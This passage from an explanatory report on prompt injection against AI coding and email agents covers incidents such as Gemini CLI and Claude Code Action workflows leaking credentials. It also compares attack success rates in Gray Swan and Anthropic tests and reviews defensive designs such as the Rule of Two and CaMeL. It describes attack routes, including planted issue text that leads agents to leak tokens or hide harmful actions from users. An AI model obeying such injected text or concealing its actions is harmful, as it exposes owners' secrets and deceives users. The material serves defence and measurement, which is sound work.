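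Claude Code Action had a similar gap between its tools. Anthropic had isolated the command-running tool and removed credentials from its environment whenever people without write access could start the agent. But the file-reading tool ran outside that isolation and could still access the API key. Microsoft showed this in its own lab, reported it on 29 April and confirmed that version 2.1.128 fixed it on 5 May.

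### How an issue could lead to control of a repository

The Google workflow is the best example of how a narrow task can give an outsider wide access. Its agent only had to choose a label for each new issue, but Lisichkin lists the workflow's permissions as

- read access to the repository's contents and packages
- write access to issues and status reports
- write access to "actions", which allowed it to start other workflows
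- permission to request identity tokens, which a workflow can use to sign in to outside services such as a cloud provider.

Google's developers had kept the GitHub token out of the agent's environment and noted in the file that the job ran on untrusted input. But an earlier step in the same workflow had saved the token to the runner's disk, where the agent could read it. An attacker couldn't use that token to change the code directly, but could use it to start a second workflow that had permission to do so, and could choose which version of the code that workflow ran. This would let the attacker obtain the second workflow's token and then change Gemini CLI's main code, which many developers install.

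Pillar used an injected issue in Draco, a live Google repository, to make the agent publish credentials, which the researchers quickly removed. They reproduced the full route to changing Gemini CLI's code only in copies of the workflows in their own organisation, after weakening the agent's system prompt. This shows that the permissions allowed the takeover, but not how often the original prompt would have stopped it. Lisichkin adds that the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, yet complied with a request that didn't mention secrets. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested were similarly inconsistent.

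Pillar reported the flaw on 16 April 2026, and Google disabled the workflow in several repositories the next day. The researchers had found the flaw in at least eight other Google repositories and traced its wider spread to Google's example files. On 24 April Google released Gemini CLI 0.39.1, which enforces the maintainers' list of permitted commands even in the mode that approves every action automatically. Earlier versions ignored the list in that mode, so permitting one harmless command in effect permitted them all. Lisichkin warns that a list which includes a command for reading files would still allow secrets to leak.

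These fixes protect in different ways. New instructions in a system prompt make the model less likely to obey an injection, but Guan told SecurityWeek that the Gemini agent still had the same tools after Google added such instructions. Blocking a single command closes one way to obtain a secret, but Guan notes that others remain. Of these fixes, an enforced list of permitted commands depends least on the model, because it limits what the agent can do even when the model obeys an injection.

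Google fixed an injection problem in Gemini CLI after a report by the security company Aikido, and more reports followed in August 2026. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a route from a public issue to one of Google's cloud projects. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) covers findings by Novee Security that a single issue could compromise workflows using agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The OpenAI workflow looks for duplicate issues, according to SC Media.

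Maintainers could easily have missed the earlier warnings. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies had published an advisory or registered a public identifier for the flaws Guan found. Projects pinned to an old version would have received no official notice to update.

### Injected text and malicious code

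Reports on coding agents often count prompt injection and malicious code together. A prompt injection works only if the model follows it, whereas malicious code does harm by running on the machine, even if the model never processed its contents. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if the model had ignored every instruction in the repository.

Google's advisory of 24 April, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two flaws in Gemini CLI. An attacker would exploit the first, in the list of permitted commands, through injected text. The second was that when the program ran without a person present, it trusted whatever folder it was in and loaded settings from it. An outsider could put a hostile settings file in a pull request, and the software could run the attacker's code without the model accepting any instruction.

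The two flaws are easy to confuse because both have been linked to a severity score of 10, the maximum. Lisichkin links that score to the injection flaw that Pillar found. But the official vulnerability record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), also has a score of 10 and describes only the settings file flaw, so it would be a mistake to count it as a critical prompt injection. An assessment in that record by the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no known exploitation as of 24 June.

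404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its repositories after hackers added malware to steal the credentials of people who opened the code in tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. Coding agents were the target, but the incident is not evidence that anyone fooled a model with text. Neither are the four repository-link cases in LivePI, where the harm came from code in a package.

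The categories can overlap, because injected text can cause an agent to run malicious code. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes such an attack on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer asks the agent to check whether a third-party library is safe, and text scattered through the library's source code leads the agent to run the attacker's program during the check. The attack worked on several recent models in modes that approve actions automatically, and it needed no special settings file or connector. It counts as a prompt injection here because a model that ignored the text would not have run the program.

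## What tests show when channels are compared

Incidents show what an injection can do in a channel, but not which channel is most exposed, because hardly anyone records failed attacks. Several organisations have attacked the same models in different settings and counted how often the attacks succeeded. Their rankings of the settings conflict, sometimes even for the same model.

Most of these tests sort scenarios by what the agent does, such as calling tools, writing code or operating a graphical interface. These categories don't match the channels described so far. One "tool use" figure can cover emails, product reviews and data from household devices, so a low average can hide a high rate for one of them.

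### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition held by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design it. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

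The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, each with a harmless task, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action for the agent to take. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email and has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The organisers kept the harmful actions close to the agent's task, so an agent couldn't reject them just because they looked out of place.

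An attack usually also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. Dziemian and colleagues added this *concealment* requirement because users tend to read only that answer, and the log of the agent's actions is too long for most people to check. In 32 of the scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the answer on concealment and sometimes on other criteria. The other nine scenarios used only one of these checks.

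The test was much harder for attackers because they also had to conceal the attack in the model's answer. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, but only about 53% of those also concealed it, for a success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, only 24% of the attempts that produced the harmful action also concealed it, and the success rate was 0.5%. Without the concealment requirement, attackers would have succeeded roughly two to four times as often.

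Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts for tool use, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. With so many attempts, chance is unlikely to explain these differences, but the choice of scenarios might. Only eight scenarios covered computer use, and three of the models couldn't attempt them because they don't process images. The coding scenarios began with transcripts of real coding sessions, while a language model simulated some of the tool results in the tool-use scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the real transcripts looked more like the models' safety training, which would make coding seem safer than tool use for reasons unrelated to the channel.

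The ranking of channels also varied by model. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%), as did attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% versus 8.9%). The most effective kinds of attack usually differed between settings, so an attack that works well on a coding agent may be a poor test of an email assistant.

### Whether the rates are an upper bound

The competition's attackers knew things that a real attacker, such as a stranger sending an email, would have to guess or find out. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action the agent had to take and which tools it had already used. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters they normally run around their models. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an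 agent is in a single turn, and warn against treating them as the frequency of real attacks.

"Upper bound" fairly describes the attacker's knowledge, but a skilled attacker could exceed the measured success rates. The rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, and they count every trial run as an attempt. Participants asked for a verdict on only about 68,000 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. The rates are lowered further by the concealment rule and by the one-turn limit, which excludes attacks that build up over several exchanges.

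Even a low success rate added up over thousands of attempts. Only 0.5% of the roughly 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in each of 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

The organisers ran each attack only once, which adds some noise. When they repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed. Even on the Claude and GPT models, where repeats were relatively reliable, only 50% or somewhat more of the attacks succeeded a second time.

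### What repeated attempts add

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic broke down results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. In a graphical interface, with the model reasoning at length before it answered, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

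If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts (1 − 0.822^8 ≈ 79%), and success would have been almost certain by the 200th. The actual rate rose much more slowly because the scenarios differed in difficulty, as they did for Opus 5.

The Opus 4.6 test may have had 14 scenarios, like Anthropic's later computer-use tests, since 11 of 14 is 78.6% and 8 of 14 is 57.1%. If so, three scenarios withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards, and six did so with safeguards. Persistence helps an attacker most in scenarios of medium difficulty, because a few tries are enough in the easiest ones and even 200 may fail in the hardest.

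Later results show the same pattern. When Claude Opus 5 ran without safeguards in Anthropic's July 2026 browser test, about 48 of 1,290 injection attempts succeeded. All the successes were in 11 of the 129 scenarios, where about 43% of attempts worked.

The number of attempts to assume depends on the channel. Someone attacking a mailbox can send hundreds of different emails, and the owner may never open them. In a small group chat, colleagues would probably notice the third strange message. Anthropic says that, in general, repeated attempts make detection more likely. The attack success rate after many attempts is therefore a better guide for email, and the rate after one or a few attempts is better for a closely watched chat.

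### Anthropic's tests of coding, computer use and browsing

Over 2026, coding went from safer than computer use to less safe in Anthropic's results. Opus 4.6 looked much safer in coding. For Opus 4.8, with extended thinking and without safeguards, injections succeeded at almost the same rate in both, in 7.03% of attempts in coding and 7.14% in computer use. Without extended thinking, the rates were 17.44% in coding and 6.21% in computer use. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, coding was more than 100 times worse.

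Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and three other models with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The browser test used attacks that professional red-teamers had first developed against Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, first without and then with added safeguards. The safeguards in the coding and computer use tests were *probes*, detectors that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test instead used *auto mode*, which adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. All the models used extended thinking.

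| Model | Coding, original attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 56.87% → 12.80% | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2.64% → 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% → 2.42% | 86.87% → 34.09% | 2.50% → 1.93% | 6.04% → 0.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% → 0.39% | 90.93% → 18.21% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.09% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% → 0.09% | 19.47% → 15.76% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.28% → 0% |

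Readers can reasonably compare models within a column, or results with and without safeguards within a cell, but comparing one column with another is much riskier because the tests differ.

The two coding columns show how much the attack success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the second version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, and Opus 5 went from resisting better than Fable 5 to resisting slightly worse. Testing with only the original attacker would have made coding with Opus 5 look fairly safe.

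Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test, not a realistic threat, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used to test it. That is a reasonable objection to treating 90.93% as a forecast, but it also applies to the 2.68%, since the original attacker had the same advantage. The low rate therefore partly reflects the limits of the original attacker, and a determined person might do better than it did.

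### When a different model answers

Fable 5.1's poor coding results come almost entirely from an older model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. If a classifier flags a request as possibly involving hacking or dangerous biology, the system passes it to an earlier Claude model, a step Anthropic calls a *fallback*.

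In the coding test with the original attacker, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, the system redirected about 64% of requests, and again all the successful attacks were on requests the fallback model answered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without following an injection.

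This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks. The classifier controlled which requests reached the model, and the redirected ones may have contained stronger attacks. But an earlier result supports Anthropic's explanation. In July, before these tests included fallbacks, 0.45% of coding attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded. In the later test, 9.70% succeeded against Fable 5, which had 99% of its requests redirected.

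The fallback also affected the browser results. The session switched to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts on Fable 5.1, or about 121 of 1,100. Of the 29 successful attacks, 20 were in those attempts, a success rate of about 17%. In the roughly 920 attempts without a switch, eight attacks succeeded, or about 0.9%.

So a safeguard against one danger increased exposure to another. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The coding figure for Fable 5.1 mainly measures Opus 4.8, while the computer-use figure mostly measures Fable 5.1, since the system redirected only 10% of those requests. Part of the gap between the coding and computer-use figures therefore comes from the difference between the two models.

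### The zero in the browser test

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios when auto mode was on. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios.

The July results for other models suggest that auto mode, in which software checks both incoming text and outgoing actions, provides most of the protection. With it, models that were easy to fool did about as well as a resistant one. Without safeguards, attackers broke 71 of the 129 scenarios for Mythos 5, and 29.7% of attempts succeeded. With auto mode, its rate was also zero. For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the rate from 31.5% to 0.08%, which is one successful attempt.

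Safeguards don't always help this much. In an earlier Anthropic test of Claude Opus 4.5, the first safeguards for the company's browser extension reduced the success rate per attack encountered only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved version reduced it to 1.4%.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. For the later browser test, the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, so the attacks were not adapted to auto mode. Chen and colleagues found that revising attacks can make a very large difference, although they tested agents without auto mode.

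Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes, so the results without safeguards don't apply to any version that people use. Customers who leave auto mode off have the probes but not the check on actions, and the browser test has no separate result for that setup.

### The same attacks on different developers' models

To compare developers, Gray Swan built a benchmark of fixed attacks from its competitions. The edition in Anthropic's July system card contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and tool use. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

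| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more than the 2.0% an attacker achieved against Claude Opus 5 in 15 attempts.

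These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the other two companies and proposed the original competition. However, the Claude models had no added safeguards, while Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may have had some. This difference should have favoured Anthropic's competitors. The Claude models' advantage is also large, and they resisted best in the competition too, where participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

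Each participating developer also received the competition attacks on its own models, for research into making those models more robust. Later models may therefore have learned to resist this family of attacks specifically, so a low score on the benchmark is weaker evidence about how they would handle unfamiliar kinds of attack.

Test results also depend on which models the attacks had already worked on. In the competition, the 44 attacks in the benchmark that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5. A test made mostly of attacks on weak models would therefore overstate how well strong models resist attacks. Gray Swan's newer benchmark reduces this problem by using attacks that worked on several models.

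Models that took part in a competition have the opposite problem, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic warned in July that its results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were not comparable for this reason, and it later stopped reporting results for models that participants had targeted.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 includes a second edition, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0% overall, with 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

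That order conflicts with both of the earlier ones. In the competition, tool use was the easiest setting to attack, but here no attack on it succeeded. Coding also looks far safer than it did against Shade. The fallback doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two coding results. In the benchmark, about half of the coding requests went to Opus 4.8, yet across all settings only one attack on a fallback model succeeded in 1,653 runs. Apparently the benchmark's fixed attacks were too weak to beat even the older model, while Shade's were strong enough.

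### Why the rankings disagree

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. The clearest evidence of how much this matters comes from Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic published two sets of results. Between the July card and the card for Fable 5.1, its coding rate rose from 0.56% of attempts to 2.68%, while its computer-use rate fell from 0.54% to 0.18% and its browser rate from 3.70% to 2.09%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, its rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%.

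The fallback accounts for much of the change in coding, since Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 in the second test. The browser test had also lost 19 scenarios, and the benchmark had gained nine. The change in computer use amounts to only ten successful attempts out of 2,800. The July figures for coding and computer use are the same, but comparing the July coding figure with the later computer-use figure would make coding look three times as risky.

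Gray Swan discovered that runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the default setting had changed. After the correction, Opus 5's attack success rate in computer use without thinking was 3.57%, not 0.39%. The corrected results suggest that thinking makes Opus 5 much more resistant in computer use, where it had earlier appeared to make little difference.

Tests that look alike can also differ in difficulty. In Anthropic's earlier browser test, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards. In the July test, the rate for the newer Opus 4.8 was 31.5%. The July test used different scenarios, and red-teamers wrote its attacks by hand, so the higher rate doesn't show that Anthropic's models became worse, and figures from successive cards don't form a trend.

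Giving the attacker more attempts and letting it adapt can reverse a ranking of models, even if nothing else changes. Chen and colleagues tested seven agents. On the original injections, GPT-5.5 was the most resistant, with 0.49% of tasks broken, compared with 2.05% for Claude Sonnet 5. Once the attacker could revise the injections, Sonnet 5 was much more resistant than GPT-5.5. The attacker broke 284 of the 1,024 tasks for all seven agents, so some tasks seem hard to protect whichever model does them.

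An automated attacker may also be better at fooling the models it trained on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes another use of Shade, in which Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded sessions of coding agents and personal assistants, each with an injection at a chosen point. It advises caution in comparing models, because Shade had trained against Claude models and a model may behave oddly when it takes over a session that another model began. Shade's training against Claude should make Claude look worse than its competitors, other things being equal.

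Two smaller studies compare channels more directly, each with one kind of agent or attack, and they don't agree on a simple ranking either. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tested one class of attack in three simulated services. Averaged over models and goals, the attack succeeded 69.8% of the time in email, 59.3% on GitHub and 55.0% in Slack. The attacker's goal mattered about as much as the service. Attempts to delete data succeeded 73.0% of the time on GitHub but 54.0% in Slack, and data theft through email succeeded most often, at 79.4%.

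The *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* compared six sources of text for one agent: web pages, documents, email, chat messages, a searchable knowledge base and *skills*, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task. Attacks through skills had the highest rate of full success, at 15.2% of runs. This is plausible, because an agent loads a skill to follow it but opens an email mainly for information. The wording of the attack had a similar effect. When the text was delivered directly, the most effective method succeeded in 16.6% of runs and the plainest in 5.5%.

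The comparisons with and without safeguards are the most useful of these results because the model, attacks and scenarios stay the same. They show that safeguards greatly reduce successful attacks in coding and browsing, and reduce them less in computer use. Differences between channels are harder to trust unless they are large and appear with several attackers. So far, no difference between coding, tool use and computer use meets both conditions.

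### The newest models

Anthropic has released newer models since these tests. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is slightly more cautious, saying that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also improved. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November.

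The Opus 5.5 card also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. In agent tests without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Resisting text planted in a tool result and refusing a harmful request are different abilities, so a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other. The difference matters most when software presents a stranger's words as the user's own, because the injection then reaches the model as a user request.

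Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists the handling of pasted text in user messages among the behaviours that differ from Opus 5 and may need different prompting. A test of injections in tool results would not measure that behaviour.

### Channels that the tests leave out

Group chat is the most important omission. Neither the Gray Swan competition nor Anthropic's tests of coding, tool use, computer use and browsing treat it as a separate setting, although it was the only channel where every attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues compared their competition with eight earlier benchmarks, they noted whether each covered tools, coding and computer use, but had no category for conversations with several people.

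Tests that include chat may cover different risks. In the DeepSeek assessment, the agent read chat messages through a tool, so the model received them as outside content. In the group chats that Zhao and colleagues attacked, other members' messages had the same role as the owner's. An agent could do well on the first kind of test and still obey anyone in a group chat.

The rules for choosing scenarios can exclude channels without naming them. For the Beam test, Gray Swan required injection points that any malicious outsider could reasonably reach and that could hold text of any length. The first requirement excludes private team chats, where an attacker would have to be a member or use a member's account. The second excludes short fields, such as the 255-character subject lines that Zenity Labs used against Salesforce's assistant.

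Single-turn tests also miss injections that take effect later. In the competition, the agent acted immediately after receiving the attacker's text, and then the scenario ended. Such a test can't show whether the agent would save an instruction to its memory and follow it a week later, or pass it to another agent.

None of these comparisons includes a separate result for calendars or for tool descriptions from connected services. Some of the tool-use scenarios involve email, but the published averages combine it with other sources. A company that wants to know whether its email assistant is safer than its chat assistant would therefore have to run its own tests on both, with the same model, goals and number of attempts.

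## Design choices that lower a channel's exposure

Several proposals start from the observation that an injection can do the most harm when one system reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send messages or change things. Removing any one of these capabilities limits what an attacker can achieve, even if the model still obeys the injected text. A company can therefore make its email assistant safer without knowing whether its chat assistant is more exposed.

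### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is named for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending out its owner's data. Willison warned that people easily create this combination by accident when they connect tools from different developers. A single tool can also provide all three. One GitHub connector could read issues filed by strangers, read private repositories and reveal the repositories' contents in a pull request.

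Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state (for example, delete a file or make a payment) or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise the agent, or some other reliable check has to be in place. A new session starts with an empty context.

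The main difference is that the trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers changes of state. The invoice fraud of October 2026 required an agent to forward an email within the company, with no secret leaving it, so Meta's rule describes the danger and the trifecta doesn't. Willison (2025) welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers*, but soon pointed out in a forum comment, posting as simonw, that Meta's diagram marks untrustworthy input plus the ability to change state as "safe". An agent with no private data can still do damage if a stranger can tell it what to delete or publish. Meta's stated aim is only to avoid the most serious consequences of an injection.

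Meta illustrates the rule with an email agent that has all three properties. The woman with the inbox could remove any one of them.

A business owner whose agent reads her email could remove untrusted text by letting the agent read only mail from people she trusts. This would keep a stranger's request for her invoices from reaching the model, but it would also block orders from new customers.

She could remove the private data. Meta's example is an agent running in a test environment, but in ordinary use she might give the agent its own email address and an empty mailbox. It could answer general enquiries, but it couldn't look up what she had agreed with a customer last month. A stranger might still get it to send something damaging in her name.

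She could also restrict sending, so that the agent writes only to trusted recipients or waits for her to check each draft. A list of trusted recipients would stop the agent from sending her invoices to a stranger, but it might not have stopped the October fraud, in which the recipient appeared to be internal. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also warns against treating internal email as safe, since an injected message could ask a coworker to approve a risky action or ignore an alert.

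In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison considers the exit path by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making a system much less useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts this path by limiting browsing to stored copies of pages and turning off deep research, agent mode, file downloads and other features. An injection in an uploaded file can still distort an answer, and data may still leak through connected apps.

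Fixed limits can also have gaps. Willison describes how Ayush Paul got Claude's web tool to reveal a user's name, home city and employer, despite a rule limiting which addresses the tool could open. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

### Planning for an agent that will sometimes be deceived

OpenAI compares an AI agent with a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. The employer sets rules for the worker but expects some customers to lie or make threats, and some of them to succeed. Other systems therefore cap the refunds a customer can receive and flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would have, and building those.

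On this view, the size of the loss matters as much as the attack success rate. Suppose a shop's agent receives 2,000 dishonest refund requests a day, 1% of them succeed, and each refund is capped at $50. The shop can expect to lose at most 2,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $1,000 a day. Halving the cap would halve that maximum, whichever model the shop uses. A limit on total daily refunds would limit the loss even if an attacker found a wording that worked every time. Such a limit matters more for AI agents than for human staff, because the same wording may work on every copy of a model.

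The comparison is less helpful for secrets. A shop can cap a refund at $50, but it can't cap the damage from a stolen password in the same way. To protect private data, the shop has to limit what the agent can read or where the agent can send the data.

OpenAI also uses the comparison to explain why filters for incoming text often miss well-made injections. Recognising an injection can be as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. For example, a plausible invoice email doesn't show whether the company owes the money.

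### Measures at each step

Developers can intervene when someone writes to the channel, when software labels the text, when the model reads it alongside other material, or when the agent acts.

| Step | Measure | Where it fits best | Cost to usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may write | Approved senders | Email and calendars | The agent can't help with strangers' enquiries |
| Who may write | Closed groups | Group chats | Guests and other companies can't use the agent |
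| How text is labelled | A separate mark for each speaker | Group chats | Small, if the chat service supplies reliable identities |
| What may be read together | Logged-out browsing | Web pages | The agent can't use the owner's accounts |
| What may be read together | Separate sessions | Browsers and code repositories | The user has to carry results between tasks |
| What may be done | Limited permissions | Connectors and coding agents | Unusual tasks fail or need a person |
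| What may be done | Human approval | Outgoing email and payments | Delays and interruptions |

Like role labels, marks for each speaker are more reliable if software enforces them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe labels that record both whether data is trusted and who may read it. If the agent produces text z from sources x and y, then

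readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

so only people who may read both sources may read the result. When an untrusted request has influenced the agent, the software lets it send data d to a group of recipients R only if every member of R belongs to readers(d).

This policy would address the earlier case in which a colleague in a group chat asked the woman's assistant for her invoices. If only she and her accountant may read the invoices, and the software treats the colleague's request as untrusted, the software will block the post even if the model agrees to the request. But someone has to label the invoices and the request correctly. If the software marked the colleague's message as trusted, the same policy would allow the agent to post the invoices.

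Separate sessions work only if nothing untrusted passes between them. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) give the example of an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If the invoice contained a fraudster's account number, starting a new session on Tuesday would not help, because the number would still be in the agent's memory.

Meta suggests a one-way switch for agents that need both the web and private data. The agent first browses without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Text from the web could still distort its work, but the agent could not send private data to the attacker.

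For coding agents, Meta suggests filtering material by author. This works better for a company's internal code than for a public project, where maintainers often want help with issues from strangers.

Limits on actions can also tighten once a session has touched sensitive material, as in the defence that Zhao and colleagues built for OpenClaw.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of actions

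Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter principle than the Rule of Two: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees. In the simplest, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. This could suit a customer-service chatbot that only has to find a customer's last order or open the right settings page.

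CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, allows more complex tasks by splitting the work between two models. Suppose the owner asks the agent to send today's schedule to her boss.

1. A *planner* model receives her request but nothing from the calendar. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has the text formatted and emails it to the boss.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the calendar text under a name, such as x, which the planner can use without seeing the text.
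3. A second, *quarantined* model formats the text. An injection in a calendar invitation can affect this model, but the model has no tools.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data came from and who may receive it.

An invitation therefore can't make the agent delete mail or add a step to the plan, but it can change what the email says. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a version without labels on the data, in which an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, and the agent then sends that reply as planned. The labels in the last step are meant to stop such leaks.

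Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected that protecting an email assistant's plan would make it only slightly less useful, because an email's contents should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. Tests suggest, however, that protecting the plan is not enough, and that protecting the data as well can make a system much less useful. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier designs that protected both reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks.

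Girrens and Wang tested the data checks in their own system, SPA, which also writes its whole plan before reading any outside text. With the checks on, no attacks of one standard type succeeded on AgentDojo. But when there was no attack, the checks reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. They mostly rejected plans that used outside data in an important action. Paying an invoice, for example, requires an account number supplied by an outsider, and the checks label that number as outside data whether it is genuine or false.

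Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of protection, because the unprotected agent in them can act without asking anyone, while many real products require approval for important actions. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the security rules into account when it plans. It can also ask its owner to vouch for a text once, such as an email listing ten jobs, instead of approving each action that follows from it. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES, the earlier system it builds on.

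Vouching for a whole email is also risky, because the owner could unknowingly approve hidden text. The software would need to show her exactly what the model will receive.

Keeping the planner from seeing the screen is harder when an agent operates a graphical interface, because the agent normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might encounter. With five attempts at each task, their system kept 57% of the performance of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 28% with one attempt.

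An injection could not add new actions to these plans, but false content on the screen could still make the agent take the wrong branch. In one demonstration, an advert disguised as a cookie notice sent the agent to an attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues also tested two kinds of cross-check, and their attacks got past both. Isolation therefore suits email and connectors better than browsers, because an action such as "send" has a clear meaning, while the effect of a click depends on what is on the page.

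### Attackers who adapt to the defence

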